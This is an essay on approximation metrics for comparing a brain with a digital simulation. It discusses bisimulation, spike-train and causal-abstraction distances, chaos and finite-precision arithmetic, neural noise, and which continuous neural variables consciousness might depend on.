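Suppose the real membrane produces an electric field that depends on the voltage but does not affect it. The membrane's state now has two variables, the voltage and the field. The observation map still gives only the voltage, and the program still contains only a voltage.

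The bound does not change. A researcher can pair each state of the membrane with every program voltage within 0.1 mV of the membrane's voltage, regardless of the field. The readouts of paired states differ by at most 0.1 mV, and each state can still match the other's transitions. Better rounding would bring the distance arbitrarily close to zero, even though nothing in the program corresponds to the field.

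If the field does affect the voltage, the distance depends on how much. If it causes a shift of up to 0.05 mV in the value towards which the membrane leaks, a program that ignores the field can be wrong by up to 0.15 mV. The field's strength affects this figure only through the size of the shift. The programmer can also correct the voltage, for example with a formula fitted to past recordings, which reduces the distance without adding a variable for the field.

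The researcher can instead add the field to the observation map, which then requires a corresponding readout from the program. If this readout is always zero and the real field reaches 2 mV per millimetre, the fields differ by that amount, and simulating the voltage more accurately cannot remove the difference. She also has to decide how much weight to give a difference in field strength relative to one in voltage. A program that calculated a number for the field would reduce the distance again.

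### Comparing noisy systems

A brain is noisy, so the same state and input can lead to different next states. Kanai and Ma suggest that the rule for how such a system changes could give a probability for each possible next state. *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes* (Abate, 2011) surveys distances between systems of this kind. Some compare the probabilities of the next state, and others compare trajectories.

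A comparison of probabilities again starts with a pairing of states. It is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε if, for every pair (*b*, *p*) and all sets of states *A* and *A*′ that correspond under the pairing,

| P(the brain goes from *b* into *A*) − P(the program goes from *p* into *A*′) | ≤ ε.

Here ε is a difference in probability, so it has no unit and does not say how many millivolts apart the systems are.

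The result depends on how finely the sets divide the states. In one of Abate's examples, two processes jump at each step to a random value centred on zero. The standard deviation of the jump is 0.4 times the current distance from zero in one process and 0.3 times in the other. If the sets distinguish only values above zero from the rest, both processes have a probability of 0.5 of landing in each set, so they match exactly. With finer sets they no longer match. For example, from a starting value of 1, the chance of landing within 0.3 of zero is about 0.55 in the first process and 0.68 in the second.

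Small differences in probability can also add up over many steps. Some of the distances in Abate's survey avoid this by multiplying differences by a factor *c* for each step that passes, so that later differences count less. If *c* is 0.9, two systems that match to within 0.01 at every step are less than 0.035 apart overall. But late differences then almost disappear. A difference that first appears after 100 steps, which is only 10 ms if each step is 0.1 ms, is multiplied by 0.00003. A researcher who wants to know whether a program preserves an experience that lasts for seconds would need a *c* much closer to 1.

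Trajectory distances estimate how likely it is that the readouts will ever be far apart. They use a function φ that is at least as large as the squared difference between the readouts and whose expected value never increases. Then

P(the squared difference ever reaches δ) ≤ φ(initial states) ÷ δ.

If φ starts at 0.01 mV², the chance that the voltages will ever differ by 1 mV or more is at most 1%.

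This method has a drawback when the brain and the program have independent noise. Suppose the voltages of two identical neurons fluctuate independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 mV. The difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 mV, and with ordinary bell-shaped noise it will eventually exceed any given limit. A perfect program with its own source of noise would do no better than a second copy of the neuron. Comparing probabilities is therefore more sensible when the noise is independent. This agrees with Turing's reply to the argument from continuity, in which he asked only for the right sort of answer.

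Abate also mentions a Wasserstein distance, which is the average difference between the possible outcomes of two systems when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. It is zero for the two identical neurons. But if the outcomes are voltages at single moments, the distance doesn't reflect their order in time, so the researcher has to use whole stretches of recording as the outcomes.

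All of these calculations except the Wasserstein distance require equations for both systems, and nobody has the equations of a whole brain. Abate describes a method that needs only samples. The researcher runs both systems many times, measures the distance between their trajectories in each run, and discards a fixed share of these distances, starting with the largest. If she discards the top 50 of 1,000, roughly 95% of future runs should stay within the largest distance that remains. With suitable numbers of runs and discards, she can attach a definite confidence level to this estimate. The method makes no assumptions about the dynamics, but it covers only a limited period, and when Abate wrote, nobody had extended it to systems with inputs. It is also difficult to apply to a living brain, because nobody can return one to the same state a thousand times.

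### Spike trains as smoothed signals

The spike-train distances of Victor and Purpura avoid the problem with late spikes, because a short delay adds only a small penalty. Van Rossum proposed another method in 2001. It turns each spike train into a continuous signal that jumps up by 1 at every spike and then decays exponentially with a time constant *T*. If *f* and *g* are the two signals, the squared distance between the trains is

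D² = (1/*T*) × ∫ (*f*(*t*) − *g*(*t*))² d*t*.

A missing spike adds 1/2 to D². A spike that is late by a time *s* adds 1 − *e*^(−*s*/*T*), which is close to 0 when *s* is much shorter than *T* and close to 1 when *s* is much longer.

In the earlier example, Simulation A produced all five of a neuron's spikes 5 ms late and Simulation B missed the last one. Their squared distances from the real neuron are:

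| | *T* = 1,000 ms | *T* = 10 ms | *T* = 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation A | 0.02 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Simulation B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The choice of *T* decides which simulation is closer, as the penalty does in Victor and Purpura's distance. The smoothed signal roughly resembles the current in a receiving cell, which also rises quickly after a spike and then decays. Someone who believes that spikes matter through their effect on the next cell could therefore set *T* to the decay time of that current, but this gives no reason to think that the same *T* is right for experience. A recording of the spikes is at distance zero from the neuron that produced them, as it is with Victor and Purpura's distances.

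### Taking the worst case over interventions

A recording differs from a neuron in what happens when someone interferes with it. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, build this into their distance. A causal model has a set of variables and an equation that determines each one from the others and from outside conditions. An intervention replaces the equations of one or more variables with fixed values. For two models with the same variables, the distance is

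d(M₁, M₂) = the maximum, over all allowed interventions and all outside conditions, of D(state of M₁, state of M₂).

D is a distance between states, and both models receive the same intervention under the same conditions. If d is at most α, the two models' predictions never differ by more than α.

One possible D is the square root of *w*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …, where *x* and *y* are the values of the variables in the two states and each *w* is a weight. Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the weights, and she may give zero weight to a variable that does not interest her. D is then a pseudometric, because the distance between two states that differ only in that variable is zero.

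A variable with zero weight can still affect the distance if the researcher allows interventions on it. Suppose a stimulus in a brain strengthens a field by one unit, and the field raises a voltage by 1 mV. In a program, the stimulus raises both numbers directly, and the number for the field affects nothing. The two models agree with and without the stimulus. But if someone holds the field at zero during the stimulus, the voltage still rises by 1 mV in the program and doesn't rise in the brain. The distance is therefore at least 1 mV, even if D compares only voltages. Without interventions on the field, the distance between voltages is zero. If the field affects nothing else, as in the membrane example, intervening on it reveals no difference, and only a weight above zero would reveal one.

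Changing one variable at a time may not reveal every difference between the two systems. If either of two pathways is enough to make a neuron fire, blocking only one doesn't stop the neuron from firing. A program in which the neuron fires regardless of both pathways gives the same result until both are blocked at once. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow interventions on any set of variables. An earlier distance by Peters and Bühlmann considers only single variables. It counts the pairs in which changing one variable has a different effect on the other in the two systems, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

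Beckers and colleagues also compare models at different grains, using a map that turns each fine-grained state into a coarse one. A researcher can either intervene on the fine model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the coarse model. The distance is the largest difference between the two results, when the outside conditions are translated in the way that makes this largest difference as small as possible.

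Taking the largest difference can be too strict, because a coarse intervention may correspond to many fine ones. To set the average temperature of a room to 70°F, one could warm the air evenly, or overheat one corner and freeze the rest. A model that contains only the average temperature will do badly in the second case, though no ordinary heater would produce it. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a version that weights each fine intervention by how likely it is to occur. Researchers who compare a brain with a coarse program must also choose between the largest difference and a weighted average, since many different patterns of current could raise the average firing rate of a brain region by the same amount. A weighted average would make unusual patterns count for little, even if experience depended on them.

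Two systems that are close in a fine-grained description can be far apart in a coarse one, because the map between the descriptions can magnify differences. Beckers and colleagues prove that an error of α in the fine model can become an error of up to *k* × α in the coarse one, where *k* measures how much the map stretches differences. If a neuron fires at −40 mV, voltages of −40.05 and −39.95 mV differ by only 0.1 mV, but in a coarse description the first is no spike and the second is a spike.

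The definitions apply only to models with no causal loops and finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. Neurons form loops, so a researcher has to use a separate variable for each quantity at each moment, such as *y*₀, *y*₁ and *y*₂. Kanai and Ma's machine with two registers and the unfolded circuit that copies it then have the same variables and equations. Holding *y* at 0 for a whole run counts as one intervention in both, since an intervention can set several variables at once. The distance between the machine and the circuit is therefore zero, although Kanai and Ma say that the two differ in causal organisation. To use this distance, they have to add a condition, such as requiring a single physical component to carry *y* throughout.

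## Does finite precision destroy anything that matters?

The discrete models of Pola and colleagues stay close to a continuous system because nearby states of that system approach each other. In a chaotic system, nearby states move apart, and a rounding error can grow until the simulated state is far from the real one. Whether this matters depends on what the approximation metric compares. A finite-precision simulation cannot follow the exact path of a chaotic system for long, and it sometimes distorts long-run averages too. But the brain is noisy, and several philosophers have argued that no process in it can rely on differences finer than the noise.

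### How quickly a small error grows

A standard example of chaos is the logistic map, which turns a number *x* between 0 and 1 into 4*x*(1 − *x*) and then does the same to the result. Two starting values that differ by a thousandth are far apart after eight steps:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 0.300 | 0.538 | 0.022 | 0.321 | 0.448 |
| Second path | 0.301 | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.258 | 0.719 |

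The gap grows unevenly, but on average it doubles at every step. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, give a general formula for how long a computed path stays reliable:

reliable time ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerance ÷ initial error).

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate. For the logistic map it is ln 2. A program using 16 decimal digits therefore keeps its error below 0.01 for about 46 steps, and one using 100 digits does so for about 325. Each extra digit adds only 3.3 steps.

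Even two algebraically equivalent ways of writing a formula can lead to different paths, because the computer rounds at different points. In *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)*, Silva, Milani and colleagues (2016) computed the logistic map with 3.8 in place of 4, multiplying 3.8 by *x* first in one program and last in the other. After 51 steps the results differed by about 0.00000005. After about 100 steps neither result was close to the true path, which the researchers estimated with 1,000-digit arithmetic.

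In a brain simulation, measuring the starting state would usually be a bigger problem than rounding, since nobody can measure the voltage of every neuron to 16 digits. If the brain's dynamics are chaotic, a second run of the same brain with one voltage a trillionth of a millivolt higher at the start would eventually diverge from the first. So neither the program nor a second run of the brain could meet a standard that requires following the same path indefinitely.

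### A true path near the computed one

Mathematicians have a partial remedy called shadowing. A computed path may stay close to the true path from a slightly different starting value, even though it isn't the true path from its own.

The doubling map is the easiest case. It turns *x* into 2*x* and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4 and 0.4 becomes 0.8. Suppose that a program makes an error of at most *e* at each step. We can treat its last value as exact and work backwards, choosing at each step the earlier value that lies nearest to the computed path. Going forwards doubles a gap, so going backwards halves it. If the true path is within *e* of the computed one at some step, then one step earlier it is within (*e* + *e*)/2 = *e*. The true path therefore stays within *e* of the computed one throughout, however long it is. (For this purpose 0 and 1 count as the same point.)

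This works because the doubling map stretches every small gap. The graph of the logistic map is flat at *x* = 1/2, and working backwards near that point can enlarge an error. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi nevertheless proved in 1987 that, for one starting value of the 3.8 version, a true path stays within 10⁻⁸ of the computed one for ten million steps. This shadowing path may start from a different value than the computed path. Silva and colleagues compared paths with the same starting value, so they were wrong to think that errors above 10⁻⁸ after 51 steps refuted the proof.

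Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas (2018), in *Dynamical systems, simulation, abstract computation*, point out that shadowing theorems hold only for systems with strong hyperbolicity, roughly meaning that nearby states separate or converge at a definite rate in every direction. Many physically interesting systems lack this property. Even where a shadowing path exists, it may not be a typical path of the system.

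### The doubling map on a computer

The doubling map also shows how untypical a true path can be. In binary notation, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. The number 0.8125 is 0.1101 in binary, and its path is:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.1101 | 0.101 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |
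| Decimal | 0.8125 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

From then on it stays at 0. The same happens to any starting value that a program stores as a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. After one step the value is a multiple of 2⁻⁵², after two steps a multiple of 2⁻⁵¹, and after 53 steps a whole number, which becomes 0 when the program drops the whole-number part.

A typical real number has endless binary digits with no repeating pattern, so its path never settles. The path is above 1/2 half the time and its long-run average is 1/2, whereas the computed average tends to 0.

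The computer doubles these numbers exactly, so rounding doesn't cause the problem. The computed path is itself a true path of the doubling map, so a true path shadows it with no error. But it starts from one of the rare numbers whose binary digits end, the only kind the computer can store in this format.

Storing exact fractions avoids the collapse to 0, and Angelidis and colleagues use them to compute a close relative of the doubling map without any error. But every fraction eventually enters a cycle. For example, 1/3 becomes 2/3 and then 1/3 again. Another remedy is to fill the empty last place with a random digit after each step. The program then never runs out of digits, and its long-run averages are accurate to within about 2⁻⁵³.

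### Wrong long-run averages

Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, tested whether the trouble occurs only with doubling. They replaced the 2 in the doubling map with other multipliers, for which the exact long-run averages are known. Their 32-bit format has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, so they could trace where each one leads. Any path through finitely many numbers must eventually repeat. They found all the cycles, calculated how likely a random starting value is to end in each, and used those probabilities to weight the averages of the powers *x*, *x*², … *x*¹⁰⁰ over the cycles. This gives the result of an ideal simulation with unlimited time and starting values.

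| Multiplier | Error in the long-run averages |
|---|---|
| 2 or another even number | Complete, since every path ends at 0 |
| 3, 5 or 7 | Small, but about a hundred times the precision of the numbers |
| 5/4 | Up to about 2.5% |
| 3/2 | Up to about 7.5% |
| 4/3 | Up to about 14% |

With a multiplier of 3/2, the exact map has cycles of every length from three steps up, but the computer's version has only ten cycles, the longest of which takes 11,050 steps. The resulting averages are wrong but plausible enough that a researcher who did not know the exact answer would have no reason to doubt them. Boghosian and colleagues argue that greater precision would not fix this.

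Their figures are for unlimited time. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the Statistical Reliability of Chaotic Simulations at Reduced Precision*, examined how the error develops over time. They took four chaotic maps, including the logistic and doubling maps, and stored the numbers with 1 to 24 significant binary digits. They calculated how the probabilities of all the storable numbers change over 10,000 steps, instead of relying on sample runs. At the highest precision, there were more than a billion such numbers. They measured the error as the Wasserstein distance between the time-averaged distribution and the exact one. If this distance is 0.01, the average of *x* is wrong by at most 0.01.

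When two paths round to the same number, they stay together from then on, so the program uses fewer and fewer of its numbers. For the logistic map with ordinary rounding, the results were:

| Significant binary digits | 24 | 11 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers still in use after 100 steps | Under 1 million | 125 | 2 |
| Steps until an initially correct distribution gives an error of 0.01 | 381 | 12 | 2 |
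| Smallest error when starting from evenly spread values | 0.0005, after 95 steps | 0.005, after 14 steps | 0.03, after 4 steps |

At 24 digits the error later rises to about 0.097, about 200 times its lowest value. Running the program for longer therefore makes the estimate worse, and Ah-Weng and Coveney recommend many short runs instead of a few long ones. More digits usually help, but the final error at 23 digits is 0.016, much smaller than at 24.

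Ah-Weng and Coveney also tried stochastic rounding, in which a value three tenths of the way from one storable number to the next has a 30% chance of rounding up. For a map with a multiplier of about 1.618, this made the final error about 165 times smaller at 24 digits but 2.4 times larger at 11. Stochastic rounding cannot move a path out of a cycle in which every calculation is exact. For example, a path in the logistic map that reaches 3/4 stays there, because 4 × 3/4 × 1/4 is exactly 3/4. Stochastic rounding has no effect on the doubling map because none of its calculations need rounding.

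### From one variable to a brain

Unlike a brain, these maps have only one variable and no noise. *When Chaos Meets Computers*, which analyzes the doubling map and related maps, warns that its results do not apply directly to most chaotic systems.

One reason is that cycles become much longer as the number of possible states grows. According to *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025), the longest cycle of a map such as the ones above grows roughly as the square root of the number of storable values. For one 64-bit variable between 0 and 1, the longest cycle is about two billion steps, or two and a half days of simulated time at 0.1 ms per step. If the same rule holds for two such variables that vary independently, it is about 15 million years.

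Turbulence is a better comparison to a conscious system than a one-variable map is, because it also involves many interacting variables. Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty of direct numerical simulation under the influence of rounding*, simulated turbulent flow through a channel. After every time step, they either rounded the state to a coarser format or added random noise similar in size to the rounding error. With stochastic rounding or added noise, a 16-bit format that stores ten binary digits of each number gave nearly the same averages and fluctuations as higher precision. Ordinary rounding distorted the fluctuations. At 8 bits, the flow stopped changing under ordinary rounding, because each change was smaller than the gap between storable numbers, and the program crashed with stochastic rounding or noise.

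The simulated leaky membrane whose voltage stopped 0.1 mV above rest had the same problem as the 8-bit flow. Brain simulations usually use 64-bit numbers, so rounding is unlikely to distort their statistics, though the turbulence results do not prove this.

### Comparing statistics instead of paths

Chaos is a good reason not to judge a simulation over long periods by the distance between its path and the brain's. Once the reliable time has passed, even an excellent program's path is about as far from the brain's as an unrelated path would be, so the distance no longer distinguishes an excellent program from a mediocre one. Averages are often easier to get right than paths, but this is not guaranteed. Galatolo and colleagues describe systems whose every step a computer can calculate to any accuracy, but whose long-run statistics no program can compute.

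Matching long-run statistics is also not enough on its own, because those statistics don't depend on the order of the values. A program that picked each value at random from the correct distribution would match the logistic map's long-run averages.

Comparing many short runs is better. The researcher puts the original system and the simulation in matching states, applies the same input or intervention to both, and compares how often each possible course of events follows. Chaos doesn't invalidate this comparison, and the result still depends on how one state leads to another. With a living brain, the researcher can only approximate this procedure, by grouping moments when the recorded state was similar.

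A simulation that passes this test goes through the right kinds of states in the right kinds of order, but not the same states at the same times as a particular person's brain would. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, uses the example of copying a slot machine. A copy that always gave the same results as the original would let someone predict a machine that is supposed to be unpredictable, so a copy that gives its own random results may be more faithful. Shores infers that an emulated brain might turn into a different person from the original. This is a problem for someone who hopes to survive as an emulation, but it is no reason to think the emulation would lack consciousness.

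### The argument from noise

If fine differences have no reliable effects in the brain, a simulation does not need to preserve them. Eliasmith applies this argument to spike timing. If exact timing mattered, each spike could carry an unlimited amount of information, because a real number has endless digits. At a resolution of 10 microseconds, a neuron that fires ten times a second could convey at most 14.7 bits per spike, and each halving of that interval would add about one bit.

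Noise prevents a neuron from using this extra capacity. A spike's arrival time varies by a few microseconds over 10 cm of axon, the fibre that carries it to other cells. Synapses sometimes fail to release neurotransmitter, and the amount they release varies. Eliasmith cites work by Rieke and colleagues in which neural coding was most efficient at a resolution of 0.4 ms, where each spike carried about 3 bits. He adds that the same noise would limit any code based on voltages.

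The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that background noise prevents biological processes from depending on unlimited precision. Chaos does not undermine the argument. Rounding a voltage may send a simulation down a different path, but a random disturbance of the same size would do the same to the brain.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the argument in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. As Shores explains it, noise always pushes an analog device slightly off the correct value, while a digital device can't represent values that fall between its steps. Once the steps are as small as the errors due to noise, the digital device is no less accurate than the analog one. A 16-bit program that represents voltages in steps of 0.003 mV meets this condition if neural noise amounts to a millivolt or more.

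Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, prove a related theorem about analog systems that change in discrete time steps, including networks of noisy spiking neurons. Without noise, a single exact voltage could store infinitely many digits for use in a calculation. With any analog noise, however slight, these systems can compute no more than a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states like Kanai and Ma's device for counting 1s. The theorem limits what a noisy system can compute, but it does not imply that the system's physical states are discrete. Someone who thinks experience depends on the physical state, and not only on the computation, can therefore accept it.

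Rounding errors are not always random, which weakens the comparison between rounding and noise. The simulated membrane gets stuck above its resting potential every time, and the doubling map ends at 0 even though no single step contains an error. A program that includes its own noise is less prone to such failures, as the doubling map with a random last digit and the 16-bit turbulence runs illustrate. The noise argument is therefore more convincing for a simulation that reproduces the brain's noise than for one that leaves it out.

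### How noisy is the cortex?

The most direct evidence comes from London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*. They recorded from neurons in the cortex of living rats and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 more in the neurons that receive its signals. From this they calculated that membrane voltages must fluctuate by roughly 2.2 to 4.5 mV for reasons unrelated to any stimulus, which is more than twice the effect of one incoming excitatory signal. They concluded that the cortex can compute reliably only if it uses firing rates or very large, fast rises in voltage. Such rises were very rare in their recordings, so they favoured firing rates.

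A model network in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* shows how a system can tolerate this. A little noise noticeably shifted the network's spikes but barely affected how accurately one could reconstruct the stimulus from them. With 30 times as much noise, the activity pattern looked completely different, yet the reconstruction error rose only modestly.

Other recordings are less noisy. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice feeling objects with their whiskers, and tracked the whisker movements closely. More than 70% of the spikes fell within brief, millisecond-scale periods after a touch. The number of spikes varied less than it would if they occurred at random, and often as little as is theoretically possible. Some of the apparent noise in other experiments may therefore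 come from behaviour that the researchers did not control.

Irregular firing does not prove that neurons are noisy either. In a model in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons follow a deterministic rule, but their spikes look random and come at different times in each trial. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons use spike counts or spike times. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* contains a critique of the models behind the claim that neurons are too imprecise to use timing.

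The outcome determines how heavily a researcher studying the neural code should penalize small shifts in time when measuring the distance between spike trains. It matters much less for the choice of computer, since an ordinary program can represent time in steps well below a millisecond.

A population of neurons can also need to be simulated more precisely than the noise in single neurons suggests. Suppose that the voltages of 10,000 neurons fluctuate independently by 2 mV, and all of them then rise by 0.1 mV. In any one neuron, the noise hides the change. But the noise in the average voltage is only 2 ÷ √10,000 = 0.02 mV, a fifth of the change. If something in the brain responds to the average, a simulation has to reproduce that average to within a few hundredths of a millivolt. A rounding error that raised every voltage by 0.1 mV would then matter, even though it is far smaller than the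 noise in each cell.

### Could the noise itself matter?

Shores instead proposes an "argument for noise". He cites work by Murray in which analog noise helped artificial neural networks learn, because random errors led them to try new connection strengths. Shores believes digital noise may be an inadequate substitute, since analog noise can take infinitely many values. He also cites findings that neural noise is 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones and a single event can have long-lasting effects. Following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, he associates 1/f noise with "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve.

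Sandberg and Bostrom propose simulating the noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but eventually repeats. The repetition need not matter in practice, since the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 numbers. A computer can also take random numbers from a physical source.

Neural noise is not a serious obstacle to digital simulation. A programmer can approximate 1/f noise by adding random signals that vary on timescales from a millisecond to seconds, and can draw from distributions with frequent extreme values. A membrane voltage can't have the infinite variance of Mandelbrot's wild randomness, because it stays within a range of a few hundred millivolts.

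Murray's result also doesn't require infinitely many values. A network can try new connection strengths just as well if the random changes come in very small steps. The steps would matter only if learning depended on distinctions finer than the steps, and the rest of the noise in the brain would swamp those distinctions.

Shores also suggests that an analog brain might feel different from a digital one, much as some audiophiles say that analog recordings sound better. If an audiophile does hear a difference, something in the sound or in her ear produces it, and a good enough simulation could include its effects on her brain and behaviour. But if the claim is that continuous physical change contributes to experience directly, simulating the noise more accurately cannot settle it, because the dispute would be about whether calculating numbers that vary like the noise is enough.

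### Precision is not the same as relevance

The noise argument limits how precisely a simulation must represent a variable, but it gives no reason to leave the variable out. Suppose that an electric field in the brain ranges from 0 to 2 mV per millimetre, with noise of about 0.1. A program then needs only about 20 levels to represent the field as precisely as the noise allows, so it can use 5 bits instead of 64.

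To justify leaving the field out, a researcher would have to show that its full range of 2 mV per millimetre makes no difference to anything that matters. Given Eliasmith's assumption about spike trains, a field whose effects on spikes cannot be distinguished from noise carries no information that cognition could use. But more accurate measurements of spike noise would not show whether the field contributes to experience in some other way.

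## Which continuous variables might consciousness depend on?

Researchers have proposed continuous variables ranging from the timing of single spikes to the flow of energy through living cells. For most of them, experiments show that changing the variable changes what neurons do, and some also vary with sleep, anaesthesia or perception. The further claim that a variable is constitutive of consciousness comes from theories of consciousness, which differ on the candidates, and it is doubtful whether experiments of this kind can settle it. The candidates also differ enormously in the spatial and temporal detail needed to describe them. One number per second might describe the potassium concentration around a patch of cortex well enough, whereas the electric field inside a cell membrane changes over a few nanometres.

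### Spike timing and membrane voltage

Almost everyone accepts that spikes matter, because they carry signals from one neuron to the next. In the mice that felt objects with their whiskers, most spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, so a metric for preserving such signals should track spike times to about a millisecond. Tracking the whole membrane voltage requires more precise timing. The voltage rises by about 100 mV in roughly half a millisecond during a spike, so a simulated spike that comes a tenth of a millisecond late is wrong by about 20 mV during the rise. Between spikes the voltage changes more slowly, and steps of a few tenths of a millivolt are smaller than the noise in a single neuron.

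Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a case that separates the voltages from the computation. Their model has five cortical neurons and two input nodes. Green light switches on both nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switches on one node and makes only one neuron fire. They recorded every neuron's voltage under green light and replayed the recording through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that injects current whenever a neuron's voltage departs from a prescribed value.

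Under red light, the clamp forced the neurons through the pattern for green. Under green light, they followed that pattern on their own, so the clamp injected nothing. Every voltage was then the same as it would have been without the clamp, but the network could no longer have responded differently to another colour. The clamp therefore changed nothing about experience if experience consists in the voltages, but did change it if experience consists in the computation. Gidon and colleagues find it paradoxical that an idle device could change experience. They take this as a reason to doubt that computation produces consciousness, but it does not show that voltage does.

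Kanai and Ma exclude from a system's organisation any part that plays no role in producing its present state. They could reply that a clamp that injects no current might not count, in which case the network keeps its organisation. But this reply is awkward for them because they also compare systems under interventions, and if an experimenter altered one neuron's voltage, the clamp would push it straight back.

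### Graded signals in dendrites and axons

A spike is all or nothing, but many other signals in a neuron are graded, meaning that they can have any size. They occur in the axon and in the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals from other cells. Shu, Hasenstaub and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of ferret cortex (*Modulation of intracortical synaptic potentials by presynaptic somatic membrane potential*, 2006). When they slightly raised the voltage of the first cell's body, its spikes changed shape in the axon and produced a larger average response in the second cell. This qualifies the textbook view that only the number and timing of spikes matter. The effect is local because the voltage change fades along the axon within a few hundred micrometres to about a millimetre.

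The evidence on dendrites is more closely connected with consciousness. The large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex have a long dendrite that reaches towards the brain's surface, where it receives much of the feedback from other areas. Suzuki and Larkum (2020), in *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, used light to raise the voltage at the far end of these dendrites in mice. In awake animals, this made the cell bodies fire strongly. Three anaesthetics each blocked this effect, although the neurons could still fire. Blocking certain receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine, or inactivating part of the thalamus, had the same result.

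Building on this finding, Aru, Suzuki and Larkum propose in *Cellular Mechanisms of Conscious Processing* (2020) that conscious processing depends on the coupling between the two ends of these neurons. One objection is that anaesthetics have many other effects, so the loss of coupling could accompany unconsciousness without constituting it. Three chemically different drugs have a similar effect, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't show whether the loss of coupling constitutes unconsciousness or only causes it.

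A simulation with one voltage per neuron cannot represent this coupling. It would need at least a second voltage for the upper dendrite and a variable for how strongly the two affect each other, both at a resolution of about a millisecond. If separate branches matter, the number of variables grows quickly. The Transmitter's *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* reports a study of the hippocampus in which changes in a neuron's dendrites came before the neuron acquired a place field, the region of space in which it fires. Dendrites that had been active together while the animal moved also stayed coordinated when it rested. Girardeau, who commented on the study, warned that some of this apparent independence could come from the surrounding network, whose cells are densely interconnected. In that case, simulating the network accurately might be enough to reproduce the activity of the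 dendrites.

### The phase of oscillations

The activity of large groups of neurons often rises and falls together. The phase of such an oscillation is its position within the cycle, expressed as an angle from 0° to 360°. In *The phase of ongoing EEG oscillations predicts visual perception*, Busch, Dubois and VanRullen (2009) showed people flashes so faint that they missed about half of them. The phase of slow oscillations in their scalp recordings just before the flash accounted for at least 16% of the variability in whether they saw it. Only some later experiments have found such an effect. Even if the effect is real, phase might only determine how well the brain transmits a signal.

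In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that neurons firing in synchrony at about 40 cycles per second might underlie visual awareness. By 2003 they no longer thought such synchrony was sufficient. The relative phase of different groups of neurons might still be part of how an experience binds colour, shape and movement together.

The time resolution a metric needs depends on the frequency of the oscillation. *Interstitial ions* (Rasmussen, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 0.5 to 4 cycles per second for delta oscillations, which are prominent in deep sleep, and 30 to 90 for gamma oscillations, which increase when an animal becomes active. To keep the phase accurate to within 18°, a twentieth of a cycle, a simulation can be off by 50 ms at one cycle per second but only 1 ms at 50 cycles per second. If only relative phases count, a delay common to all neurons, such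 as every neuron in the brain firing 5 ms late, makes no difference.

### Extracellular electric fields

Currents flowing in and out of neurons create electric fields in the fluid between cells. These fields in turn affect the neurons' membranes without using synapses, which is called ephaptic coupling. Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues measured this effect in slices of rat cortex with up to 12 electrodes (*Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, 2011). The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than 0.5 mV when the neuron was not firing, but they strongly influenced when spikes occurred, especially if the field fluctuated fewer than eight times a second. A field far too weak to make a resting neuron fire can still make a neuron near its threshold fire a little earlier or later.

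Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous Electric Fields May Guide Neocortical Network Activity*, tested whether fields also influence a whole network. They found that fields about as strong as those in a living brain could shift the slow rhythm in slices of ferret cortex. They then applied a field calculated in real time from the slice's own activity, which also changed the rhythm. The results are good evidence of a feedback loop between activity and field, but both experiments used slices. In an intact brain, a field changes together with the synaptic currents that produce it, so their effects are much harder to separate.

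Electromagnetic field theories go further and identify consciousness with a field. Johnjoe McFadden sets out the best-known version in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020). He argues that neurons process information in separate places, whereas a field combines information from many neurons into one physical thing, and experience also seems to combine information. On his theory, consciousness is the part of the brain's electromagnetic field that influences motor neurons and so can affect what a person does or says. Susan Pockett also identifies experiences with patterns in the field, but her theory does not require the field to influence behaviour.

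If McFadden is right, holding the field fixed should change how the neurons behave, so interventions can reveal that a simulation lacks the field's effects. Pockett's kind of field could affect nothing else, like the one in the earlier membrane example, so a metric would register its absence only by giving the field itself a weight above zero.

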